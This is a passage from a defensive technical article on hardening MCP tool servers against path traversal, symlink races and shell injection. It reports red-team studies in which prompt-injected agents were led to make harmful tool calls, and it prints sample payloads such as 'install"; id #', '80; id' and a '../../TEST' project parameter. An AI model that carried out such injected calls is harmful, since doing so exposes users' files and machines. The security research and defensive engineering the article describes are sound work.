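  if (rest.split(path.sep)[0] === ".." || path.isAbsolute(rest))
    throw new Error("no such path in the notes");
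  return real;
}
```

On Windows, `path.relative` returns an absolute path if the two paths are on different drives, so the code also checks for an absolute path. The two versions handle `archive/..` differently. The Python version follows the link first and refuses the request, while the Node.js version simplifies the path text first and returns the notes folder. Both results are safe because the handler opens the path that the function checked.

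### Creating a new file

A new file has no location to resolve, but its parent folder does. The handler can check the parent, add the last name and create the file:

```python
def create_note(requested, text):
    parent, name = os.path.split(requested)
    if name in ("", ".", ".."):
        raise ValueError("the note needs a name")
    target = os.path.join(inside_notes(parent), name)
    with open(target, "x", encoding="utf-8") as note:
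        note.write(text)
```

With mode `x`, the operating system refuses to create the file if anything with that name already exists, including a link to a file that doesn't exist yet. The Node.js equivalent is `fs.writeFile(target, text, { flag: "wx" })`. To change an existing file, the handler passes the whole path to `inside_notes` instead.

Windows gives some names a special meaning in every folder. For example, a program that opens `CONOUT$` writes to the console instead of a file (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*). In Python 3.13 and later, `os.path.isreserved` can recognise such names and names containing a colon.

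### What can change after the check

`inside_notes` returns a path, and `grep` looks up that path again a moment later. If another process changes a folder in between, the check no longer applies. Programmers call this a race between the time of check and the time of use. Suppose Ana's notes contain a folder called `inbox`:

| Moment | Ana's server | Another process | What `inbox` is |
|---|---|---|---|
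| 1 | Resolves and approves `/home/ana/notes/inbox` | | A folder |
| 2 | | Renames `inbox` to `inbox-old` | Missing |
| 3 | | Creates a link called `inbox` to `/home/ana/.ssh` | A link |
| 4 | Starts `grep` on `/home/ana/notes/inbox` | | A link |

`grep` follows the link and searches Ana's login keys. `create_note` has the same weakness because another process can replace the parent folder before the handler creates the file.

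An attacker who acts only through the model, as Sun and colleagues assume, can't carry out moments 2 and 3 directly. `search_text` neither renames folders nor creates links. Neil considers checking a path before use sufficient when attackers have no access to the local file system, but the attacker may be able to get that access through something else on Ana's machine:

- Another tool may change the folder. If `inbox` is a folder on one Git branch and a link on another, a call to `git_checkout` replaces one with the other. The attacker would need the two calls to overlap, and has little control over that.
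- A container may share the folder. A hostile script inside it can swap the folder and the link thousands of times a second. The script can't read Ana's keys, but her server outside the container can.
- Someone else may be able to write to the folder, for example on a network drive.

A program that already runs as Ana could also win the race, but it doesn't need to because it can read the keys itself. The race therefore matters most in shared containers, particularly since people use them to confine code they don't trust.

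### Checking while opening

The race disappears if the operating system checks each step of the path as it opens the file. This relies on file descriptors, the numbers that identify files and folders a program has already opened. A descriptor keeps referring to the same folder even if someone renames that folder or puts a link in its place.

On Linux, `openat2` can open a path relative to a folder's descriptor. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any part of the path leads outside the folder. The call also fails for all absolute paths and absolute symbolic links, even those that lead back inside.

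An attacker might also move a folder while Linux is resolving a path, so that a later `..` goes one level too high. If Linux can't rule this out, `openat2` returns the error `EAGAIN`, and the program can retry. The call requires Linux 5.6 or later, and glibc, the usual C library, has no wrapper function for it.

Go has offered a simpler interface since version 1.24:

```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/notes")
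if err != nil {
    return err
}
defer root.Close()
f, err := root.Open("2026/health.md")
```

`root.Open` follows links that stay inside the folder and refuses links that lead outside it. Neil recommends `os.Root` wherever code would otherwise join a fixed folder path to a filename from an outside source. `os.Root` also works on Windows and macOS.

These interfaces still leave some ways out of the folder:

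| Situation | Check, then open | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Go's `os.Root` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a folder for an outside link after the check | Follows the link | Refuses | Refuses |
| An absolute link leads back inside | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another disk or folder is mounted inside | Accepts | Accepts, unless the program adds `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Accepts |
| A hard link names an outside file | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

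A mount makes a disk or another folder appear at a place in the file system. Neil explains that `os.Root` allows mounts because ordinary users can't normally create the kind that would pose a risk. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so nothing in its path leads outside the allowed folder. A handler can refuse files with more than one name, but this also blocks harmless files, because some package managers and backup programs use hard links to save space.

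Some methods of `os.Root` give weaker protection than `Open`. According to the source code (Go, 2024), `Symlink` doesn't check where a new link leads, so a tool built on it could create a link to `/home/ana/.ssh`. `os.Root` wouldn't follow that link, but another tool server might.

The interfaces have had bugs of their own. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes how `root.Open("symlink/")` followed a link out of the folder on Unix systems because the path ended in a slash. Go fixed this in July 2026, in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5. In an earlier flaw, listing a folder could reveal details of outside files, such as their size, but not their contents (Go, 2026). FreeBSD replaced its first version of `RESOLVE_BENEATH` because a bug made it insecure. A developer who uses these interfaces gets the fixes only by updating the language or operating system, but doesn't have to find every mistake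 alone.

In Rust, the library cap-std represents a folder as a value of type `Dir`, and code can use it to open only what lies below that folder. The example in *cap-std 4.0.3* on docs.rs shows that opening a path fails if `..` or a link leads outside the folder. On recent versions of Linux, the library uses `openat2`, according to its README on ecosyste.ms.

This style is called capability-based, because a function can reach only the folders that its caller gives it. sunfishcode, who wrote cap-std, explains that functions that open something from a bare string take an extra argument called `AmbientAuthority`. A reviewer can search for that word to find every place where the code bypasses this restriction.

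### What Python and Node.js offer

Python's standard library has no function for `openat2`, but `os.open` accepts a folder's descriptor in its `dir_fd` argument. A handler can use this to open a path one name at a time, refusing every link:

```python
def open_note(requested):
    names = requested.split("/")
    if any(name in ("", ".", "..") for name in names):
        raise ValueError("use a plain path below the notes folder")
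    here = os.open(BASE, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY)
    try:
        for name in names[:-1]:
            below = os.open(name, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY
                            | os.O_NOFOLLOW, dir_fd=here)
            os.close(here)
            here = below
        return os.open(names[-1], os.O_RDONLY | os.O_NOFOLLOW,
                       dir_fd=here)
    finally:
        os.close(here)
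```

`O_NOFOLLOW` refuses a link only in the last name of a path, but each call here opens just one name, so the flag covers the whole path. The function returns a descriptor, which `os.fdopen` turns into an ordinary Python file. The function doesn't work on Windows because `dir_fd` isn't available there (Python, 2021).

The documented `open` function in Node.js takes a path and has no argument for a folder's descriptor. Neil points out that even `os.Root` is vulnerable to the race when Go code runs on Node.js, because `os.Root` has to use Node.js's functions there.

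For reading on Linux, a Node.js handler can open a file before checking its location. It then calls `readlink` on `/proc/self/fd/<descriptor number>`, which gives the location of the file it actually opened. If that location is outside the allowed directory, the handler closes the file without returning anything. This doesn't suit writing, since opening a file for writing can empty it or create a new one before the check.

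### Letting the model choose from a list

A tool doesn't have to accept paths at all. If Ana's notes have only a few folders, the schema can list names for them, and the handler can look up the folder that belongs to each name:

```python
FOLDERS = {"all": ".", "health": "health",
           "garden": "projects/garden"}

folder = inside_notes(FOLDERS[choice])
```

The lookup now fails for `../.ssh` because it is not a known name. The handler still calls `inside_notes` in case someone has replaced one of the folders with a link.

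For individual files, a search can return an identifier such as `n17` with each result, and a second tool, `read_note(id)`, can accept only identifiers that the server has issued. These identifiers resemble the handles in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The server has to save which file each identifier stands for, or the identifiers will stop working when it restarts.

The server can often choose the name of a new file. mcp-atlassian, for example, did not need a `download_path` argument to save attachments, because it could have put each one in a downloads folder under a name it chose.

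An injected instruction can still make the agent pick any entry on the list, so the list should contain only files that the tool is meant to open. The method suits notes better than programming projects, where an agent has to create files in many places and with particular names.

### Dangerous files inside the permitted folder

A path can pass every check and still lead to a file that makes another program run commands, such as `.git/config` in Cyata's attack. Similarly, the editor Visual Studio Code reads `.vscode/tasks.json`, which can define commands to run when someone opens a project, although it first prompts the user to confirm that they trust the project. Some agents also read a project's list of MCP servers and the commands that start them.

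Refusing these names one by one is a denylist, and denylists usually miss cases. For example, Git also recognises repositories without a `.git` folder. If a folder called `docs` contains `HEAD`, `objects`, `refs` and `config`, Git may treat `docs` as a repository and read its settings from `docs/config`, which a rule that protects only `.git` would miss.

An allowlist works well for a tool with a narrow purpose. `create_note` only has to create Markdown files, so Ana can add this check before the file is opened:

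```python
    parts = os.path.relpath(target, BASE).split(os.sep)
    if not name.endswith(".md") or any(p.startswith(".") for p in parts):
        raise ValueError("this tool only creates ordinary notes")
```

A tool that renames files needs the same check on the new name. Otherwise the model could create `a.md` and then rename it to `.git/config`. Markdown files can also be harmful, because coding agents read instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md`. An attacker who can write such a file may influence later conversations.

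A coding agent can't follow such a narrow rule, because its job is to write source code that someone will eventually run. Protecting the settings files still stops a program from starting when the user only opens the project or checks its status, but tests and builds should run in a container.

### Separate rights for reading and writing

Most tools need to read far more than they write. Ana's server could search all her notes but create new ones only in `inbox`. The risks also differ, since reading can expose a password in a project's `.env` file and writing can plant a command. A server should therefore keep separate lists of readable and writable folders, and every handler should declare which access it needs.

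Something outside the handler can enforce the division too. A container can mount the notes as read-only and `inbox` as writable. Node.js has its own permission system, with separate options for the two rights:

```sh
node --permission \
  --allow-fs-read=/opt/notes-server \
  --allow-fs-read=/home/ana/notes \
  --allow-fs-write=/home/ana/notes/inbox \
  /opt/notes-server/index.js
```

Node.js' *Permissions* calls these options a "seat belt" for trusted code. It warns that Node.js follows symbolic links even when they lead outside the permitted folders. The options therefore can't replace `insideNotes`. BellSoft's *CVE-2025-55130* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity, that let a script use crafted links to escape its permitted folder.

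The options also accept wildcards, so `/home/ana/notes*` would permit `/home/ana/notes-private` too. To let the server start `grep`, Ana has to add `--allow-child-process`, and the file limits don't apply to `grep`.

### Are MCP roots a limit?

An MCP client can use a feature called roots to give a server a list of folders relevant to the current work. The server sends a `roots/list` request, and the client returns addresses such as `file:///home/ana/notes`. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Servers should check paths against the roots, but the protocol doesn't make them do so.

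Roots restrict a server only if its own code blocks access to everything outside them, although Model Context Protocol's *Roots*, for the Ruby library, states that they "define the boundaries of where a server can operate". Anthropic rewrote much of its Filesystem server to support roots, and Embrace The Red reports that the rewrite also fixed the flaw in comparing folder names. The new checking code provided the protection, which a server would not gain by only requesting the list of roots.

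The July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated roots, and a later revision may remove them after at least twelve months. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) lists low adoption and vague meaning among the reasons. According to the specification, developers should use tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead.

Of these, only the configuration can serve as a limit, because the user sets it before any conversation begins, while the model writes the tool parameters.

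### Finishing `search_text`

Ana therefore passes the permitted folder to the server as a command-line argument in her client's configuration, and the server resolves it once:

```python
BASE = os.path.realpath(sys.argv[1], strict=True)
```

The configuration file must be outside every folder her tools can write to, or an injected call could change the boundary. `search_text` doesn't need to change, because it already passes the result of `inside_notes` to `grep`.

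The race remains, but Ana accepts it as long as no container or other person can write to her notes. If that changes, she can replace `grep` with a search in Python. `os.fwalk` provides a descriptor for each folder it visits and doesn't follow symbolic links by default. The handler can pass that descriptor as `dir_fd` and open each file with `O_NOFOLLOW`.

Her tests need a temporary notes folder with a neighbouring folder whose name starts the same way, a link to an outside folder, a link to a missing file, and two links that point to each other. `inside_notes` should refuse all four with the same message, which it should also give for `..`, an absolute path elsewhere and a folder that doesn't exist. `create_note` should refuse the name of the link to the missing file, and no file should appear where that link points.

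## Can input checks or warnings to the model stop a bad argument?

Ana's repairs change what the handler does with a value. A developer can also try to stop a harmful value earlier, by checking the arguments when a call arrives or by warning the model not to send it.

### What a schema can refuse

The schema for `search_text` originally asked for two strings and nothing else. JSON Schema lets Ana be more specific:

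```json
"inputSchema": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "pattern": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 200 },
    "folder": { "enum": ["all", "health", "garden"] }
  },
  "required": ["pattern", "folder"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` restricts `folder` to the names in the handler's list, so the argument can no longer contain a path. `minLength` rejects an empty pattern. Setting `additionalProperties` to `false` rejects any argument the schema doesn't list, which JSON Schema would otherwise allow.

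But `install"; id #`, `$(id)` and `--version` are still valid patterns, because each is a string of a permitted length. Ana could restrict the characters with a regular expression, but she may want to search for any of them. How much a schema can do depends on the kind of value:

| Value | Useful schema | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Port number | An integer from 1 to 65535 | Nothing a shell could misread |
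| Git branch | A string matching `^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._/-]*$` | Names of files, commits or missing branches |
| File path | A string with a maximum length | `..`, links and neighbouring folders |
| Search text | A string with a maximum length | Shell characters and options |

A regular expression in JSON Schema needs to match only part of the value, so `[a-z]+` would accept `main; id`. The `^` and `$` in the branch example make the pattern cover the whole name. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes JSON Schema 2020-12 the default, and in that version a validator doesn't have to enforce the `format` keyword, so a field with `"format": "uri"` may accept any string.

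Since July 2026, tool schemas can use any keyword from that version, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). For example, a Git tool could require a path for some operations and forbid one for others. But a schema still describes only the JSON value, so it can't show whether `inbox` is a link or whether the handler will paste the value into a shell command.

Shi and colleagues reproduce code from Markdownify in which the schema offered to the model lists only `url`. The handler also reads an undeclared argument, `uvPath`, from the call and passes it to the conversion code. `uvPath` is apparently the location of a program called `uv`, so if an injected instruction led the model to add that argument, the attacker might be able to choose which program the server starts.

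### Did the server check the port number?

A schema has no effect unless a program checks calls against it. Types in the server's code may not help either, because TypeScript removes them when it compiles, and Python ignores them unless a library checks them.

In create-mcp-server-stdio, the tool that finds out which program uses a port begins like this:

```js
server.tool("which-app-on-port", { port: z.number() }, async ({ port }) => {
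```

`z.number()`, from the runtime validation library Zod, rejects text. Yet the advisory for CVE-2025-54994, which OSV reproduces, describes an attack in which the argument contains a semicolon and another command. If Zod's check runs before the handler, that text never reaches `exec`.

An input check can stop the attack only if the MCP library runs it. The official TypeScript library normally does so before it calls a handler. The advisory doesn't include the library version or a test in which an injected command ran, so it doesn't show that the attack works, although the flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Anyone with the old version of the server could test this by sending `80; id` as the port and looking for a validation error.

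The code was unsafe either way. A developer might later change the type to a string so that the tool could accept service names such as `http`, and that would open the shell command to injection.

### A path inside a web address

lanhu-mcp has a tool for managing project messages, `lanhu_say`, with a string parameter called `url`. The handler takes the project number from the part of the address called `pid` and inserts it into a file path. Sun and colleagues found that it never checked whether the number was a number. An address of this form could therefore lead outside the intended folder:

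```text
https://example.com/project?pid=../../TEST
```

A stricter schema for `url` would hardly have helped, because this is a valid web address. The developer's assumption concerned a value inside the string. The handler has to extract that value first and then check it:

```python
pid = parse_qs(urlsplit(url).query).get("pid", [""])[0]
if not re.fullmatch(r"[0-9]{1,12}", pid):
    raise ValueError("the address has no valid project number")
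```

The check should run after `parse_qs`, which also decodes the value, because a check for `..` in the original address would miss `%2e%2e`. The tool could instead ask for the project number as an integer, but users would then have to find the number in the links they copy.

### Allowlists and denylists

The check on `pid` is an allowlist, which accepts only values in the format of a project number. A denylist would instead reject dots, slashes and anything else the developer thought to list.

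If an allowlist omits something legitimate, a call fails, a user complains and the developer extends the list. A harmful input missing from a denylist can go unnoticed, because the tool appears to work perfectly until someone exploits the gap.

Markdownify's incomplete repair used both an allowlist for the type of address and a denylist for private networks. The user criticized the denylist, which is hard to get right partly because an ordinary-looking name can resolve to a private address.

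An allowlist of programs isn't automatically safe. If it includes `find`, it also permits `find`'s `-delete` option, unless the handler restricts options too. Sun and colleagues consider argument lists a stronger defence against command injection than either kind of check, because they leave no place where a value could become a command.

Free text such as Ana's searches has no useful allowlist. If a developer can't describe the permitted values without excluding legitimate ones, the handler has to be safe for every value.

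### Why a filter misjudges a shell command

Some developers keep the shell and filter its input for dangerous program names or characters. The filter reads the text before the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and expands wildcards into file names, so the name of the program that starts may not appear in the text the filter checks.

The filter can also refuse harmless commands. Blocking the letters `id` also blocks "video", and blocking semicolons rejects those inside single quotes, where they don't separate commands. To classify a command correctly, the filter would have to repeat the shell's processing with the same variables and files on disk. It would also need the right shell's rules, since a filter written for bash misinterprets a line meant for cmd.exe. A language model acting as the filter may recognise more suspicious text, but it would still have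 to reproduce the shell's processing to classify commands correctly.

Sun and colleagues suggest that MCP could include a layer that rejects arguments matching known attack patterns. Such a layer would check the value without knowledge of what the handler does with it. Refusing `install"; id #` would be correct for Ana's first handler, but for the repaired one it would block a harmless search, perhaps for her own notes on command injection. The layer would probably accept `--output=/tmp/TEST`, which contains no shell characters and looks like any other option.

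Their other suggestions, restricting which sinks each tool can reach and tracking untrusted values while the server runs, account for the handler's behaviour but would require much more work from MCP library maintainers.

### What the rules require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but the requirement is a single line that doesn't define adequate validation. The specification also requires access controls and limits on how often clients can call tools. One of its example tools, `execute_sql`, takes the query as a plain string, and no ordinary schema could separate safe queries from harmful ones.

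When a check fails, the server should return an error that the model can use to correct the arguments and try again. This helps if the model got a date wrong, but it also means that a refusal doesn't end an attack, because a model following injected instructions can try again too. A limit on calls reduces the number of attempts but won't stop an attack that works the first time.

Published descriptions of these rules disagree. The rule on validation is binding, but an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site claims that the specification has no binding security requirements. Anyone can submit such a draft without endorsement from the IETF, which develops internet standards. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July 2026 revision as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators. The change is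 small for input validation, because Model Context Protocol (2025) already left security considerations to implementers.

Sun and colleagues identify three things that the protocol doesn't enforce, all of which have caused flaws in local servers:

- Conditions on an argument's meaning, such as Ana's rule that a folder must be inside her notes.
- Limits on what a tool may do, such as preventing a search tool from starting other programs.
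- Agreement between a tool's description and its code, which was missing when the "read-only" `git_diff` could overwrite files.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) calls input validation necessary, but warns that AI agents introduce risks that established defences don't adequately address. The agency's other recommendations include code audits and running tools in a sandbox, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

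OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the main risks in applications that use language models. Huang and colleagues cite its entries on insecure handling of a model's output and insecure plugin design, both of which cover Ana's first handler. They also argue that traditional input validation is ineffective against prompt injection. This is true of the text a model reads, because no filter can reliably separate instructions from data in it. Validation can work on a tool argument, though, because the handler's author can often define exactly what a port or a project number may be.

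### Models that tidy up harmful values

A model may itself change a suspicious value before sending it. This happened with context-sync and in the lanhu-mcp test, where the agent replaced a path in the `pid` position with an ordinary number.

VIPER-MCP still got the lanhu-mcp value through and confirmed its effect in the fifth round. It needed eight rounds for context-sync, or up to 32 prompts at four per round. It could also see the exact arguments the agent had sent and revise its prompts accordingly. An attacker who writes a README gets no such feedback from a stranger's computer, but can install the same open-source server and practise on it.

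The model can also break legitimate calls by tidying their arguments. If Ana searches for `3.5" disk` and the model adds a backslash before the quotation mark, her repaired handler searches for the backslash too, and that text isn't in her notes.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether some models resist better than others. They used five models in every combination, on 130 servers with known flaws. One model wrote, revised and judged the attacks, and another was the agent that received them. The table gives the number of servers in which an attack succeeded:

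| Agent receiving the attack | Attacks by GLM-4-32B | Attacks by Llama-3.3-70B | Attacks by Qwen3-235B | Attacks by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 72 | 77 | 26 | 0 | 86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74 | 80 | 29 | 0 | 86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73 | 72 | 22 | 1 | 83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 70 | 20 | 2 | 84 |

The column for attacks written by Claude Haiku 4.5 reflects only Haiku's refusal to write them, so it isn't evidence that safety training makes agents resist attacks. Haiku's row shows how it behaved as the agent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks, Haiku carried out a harmful call on 83 of the 130 servers, almost as many as the other agents.

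Without the attacks by Haiku, the average for each agent is between 61 and 67 servers. The average for each attacking model ranges from 24 to 85. The attacker therefore mattered far more than the agent, and the user of a vulnerable server can't choose the attacker.

The results show that a model's refusal to write an attack is poor evidence that it will refuse to carry one out. They don't predict how often a current model would obey a hostile README, for three reasons. VIPER-MCP sent the prompts directly to the agent, as in the rest of its tests, none of the five models was a leading model of 2026, and a server counted if any one of many attempts succeeded.

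### Warnings in tool descriptions

A host could also tell the model which arguments are dangerous. Tool descriptions rarely do this at present. Of the 1,856 that Shi and colleagues collected, 7% contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, adds it without changing the handler:

1. From a tool's name, description and schema, it estimates what the tool could do and which arguments might carry an attacker's text.
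2. It rewrites the description to include the risk, the likely type of flaw and the requests that the model should refuse.
3. Before a call, it asks the model to reconsider the user's request, the chosen tool and the arguments. Shi and colleagues call this reflection.

The new description for Ana's first handler might warn that `pattern` could reach a shell and tell the model to refuse values that look like commands.

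They tested the system with GPT-4o on 792 malicious prompts, based on publicly reported flaws in 45 servers:

| Warning in the description | Success per attempt, no reflection | Success per attempt, with reflection | Prompts that ever succeeded, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% | 3.16% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% | 0.51% |
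| Warning about the identified flaw | 6.69% | 0.04% | 0.13% |

Reflection alone stopped more attempts than the best description alone. The percentages are consistent with three attempts per prompt, or 2,376 in total. If so, 52 attempts succeeded with reflection alone and only one with both measures.

Describing the wrong flaw to the model worked nearly as well as describing the right one. Without reflection, the wrong description cut the attack success rate from 56.61% to 9.89%, and the correct one lowered it by only another three percentage points. With reflection, apparently four attacks succeeded under one description and one under the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model something specific to suspect, whether or not it is the actual flaw.

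Warnings may also make a model refuse legitimate requests, but Shi and colleagues didn't test any. A model that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%. If the warning made GPT-4o reject searches for "R&D" or `$50 deposit`, the experiment wouldn't have shown it. They could have checked by running ordinary requests on the same tools, with and without the warnings, and counting the refusals.

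The attacks were also weaker than those a determined attacker would use. Shi and colleagues adapted ten strategies from a 2023 study, and they don't report revising the prompts after seeing the new descriptions. VIPER-MCP's successes came from this kind of revision, and nobody appears to have tried it against SpellSmith. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues promise a test against adversarial attacks, but they don't include one in the results.

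Some prompts evidently worked repeatedly while others kept failing. Without defenses, 56.61% of attempts succeeded, and 64% of prompts succeeded at least once in three attempts. If attempts with the same prompt had been independent, that share would have been 92%. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the warnings may therefore be able to reuse it against many people.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, which makes the results hard to apply to current models. A newer model might follow the warnings more reliably. It might also resist most of these prompts without any warning, in which case SpellSmith would make less difference.

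Shi and colleagues claim effectiveness comparable to repairing the code, at a lower cost. Four of the 41 repairs they studied did leave the flaw exploitable, but that share of repairs can't be compared with the 0.04%, which is a share of attempts. A correct repair keeps working however many times an attacker tries.

SpellSmith is most useful when nobody can change the server, for example because its code is unavailable or its maintainer has stopped responding. The host could then add the warnings and the extra check, though this would require another model response for each call. A maintainer who can edit a tool's description can usually edit its handler too.
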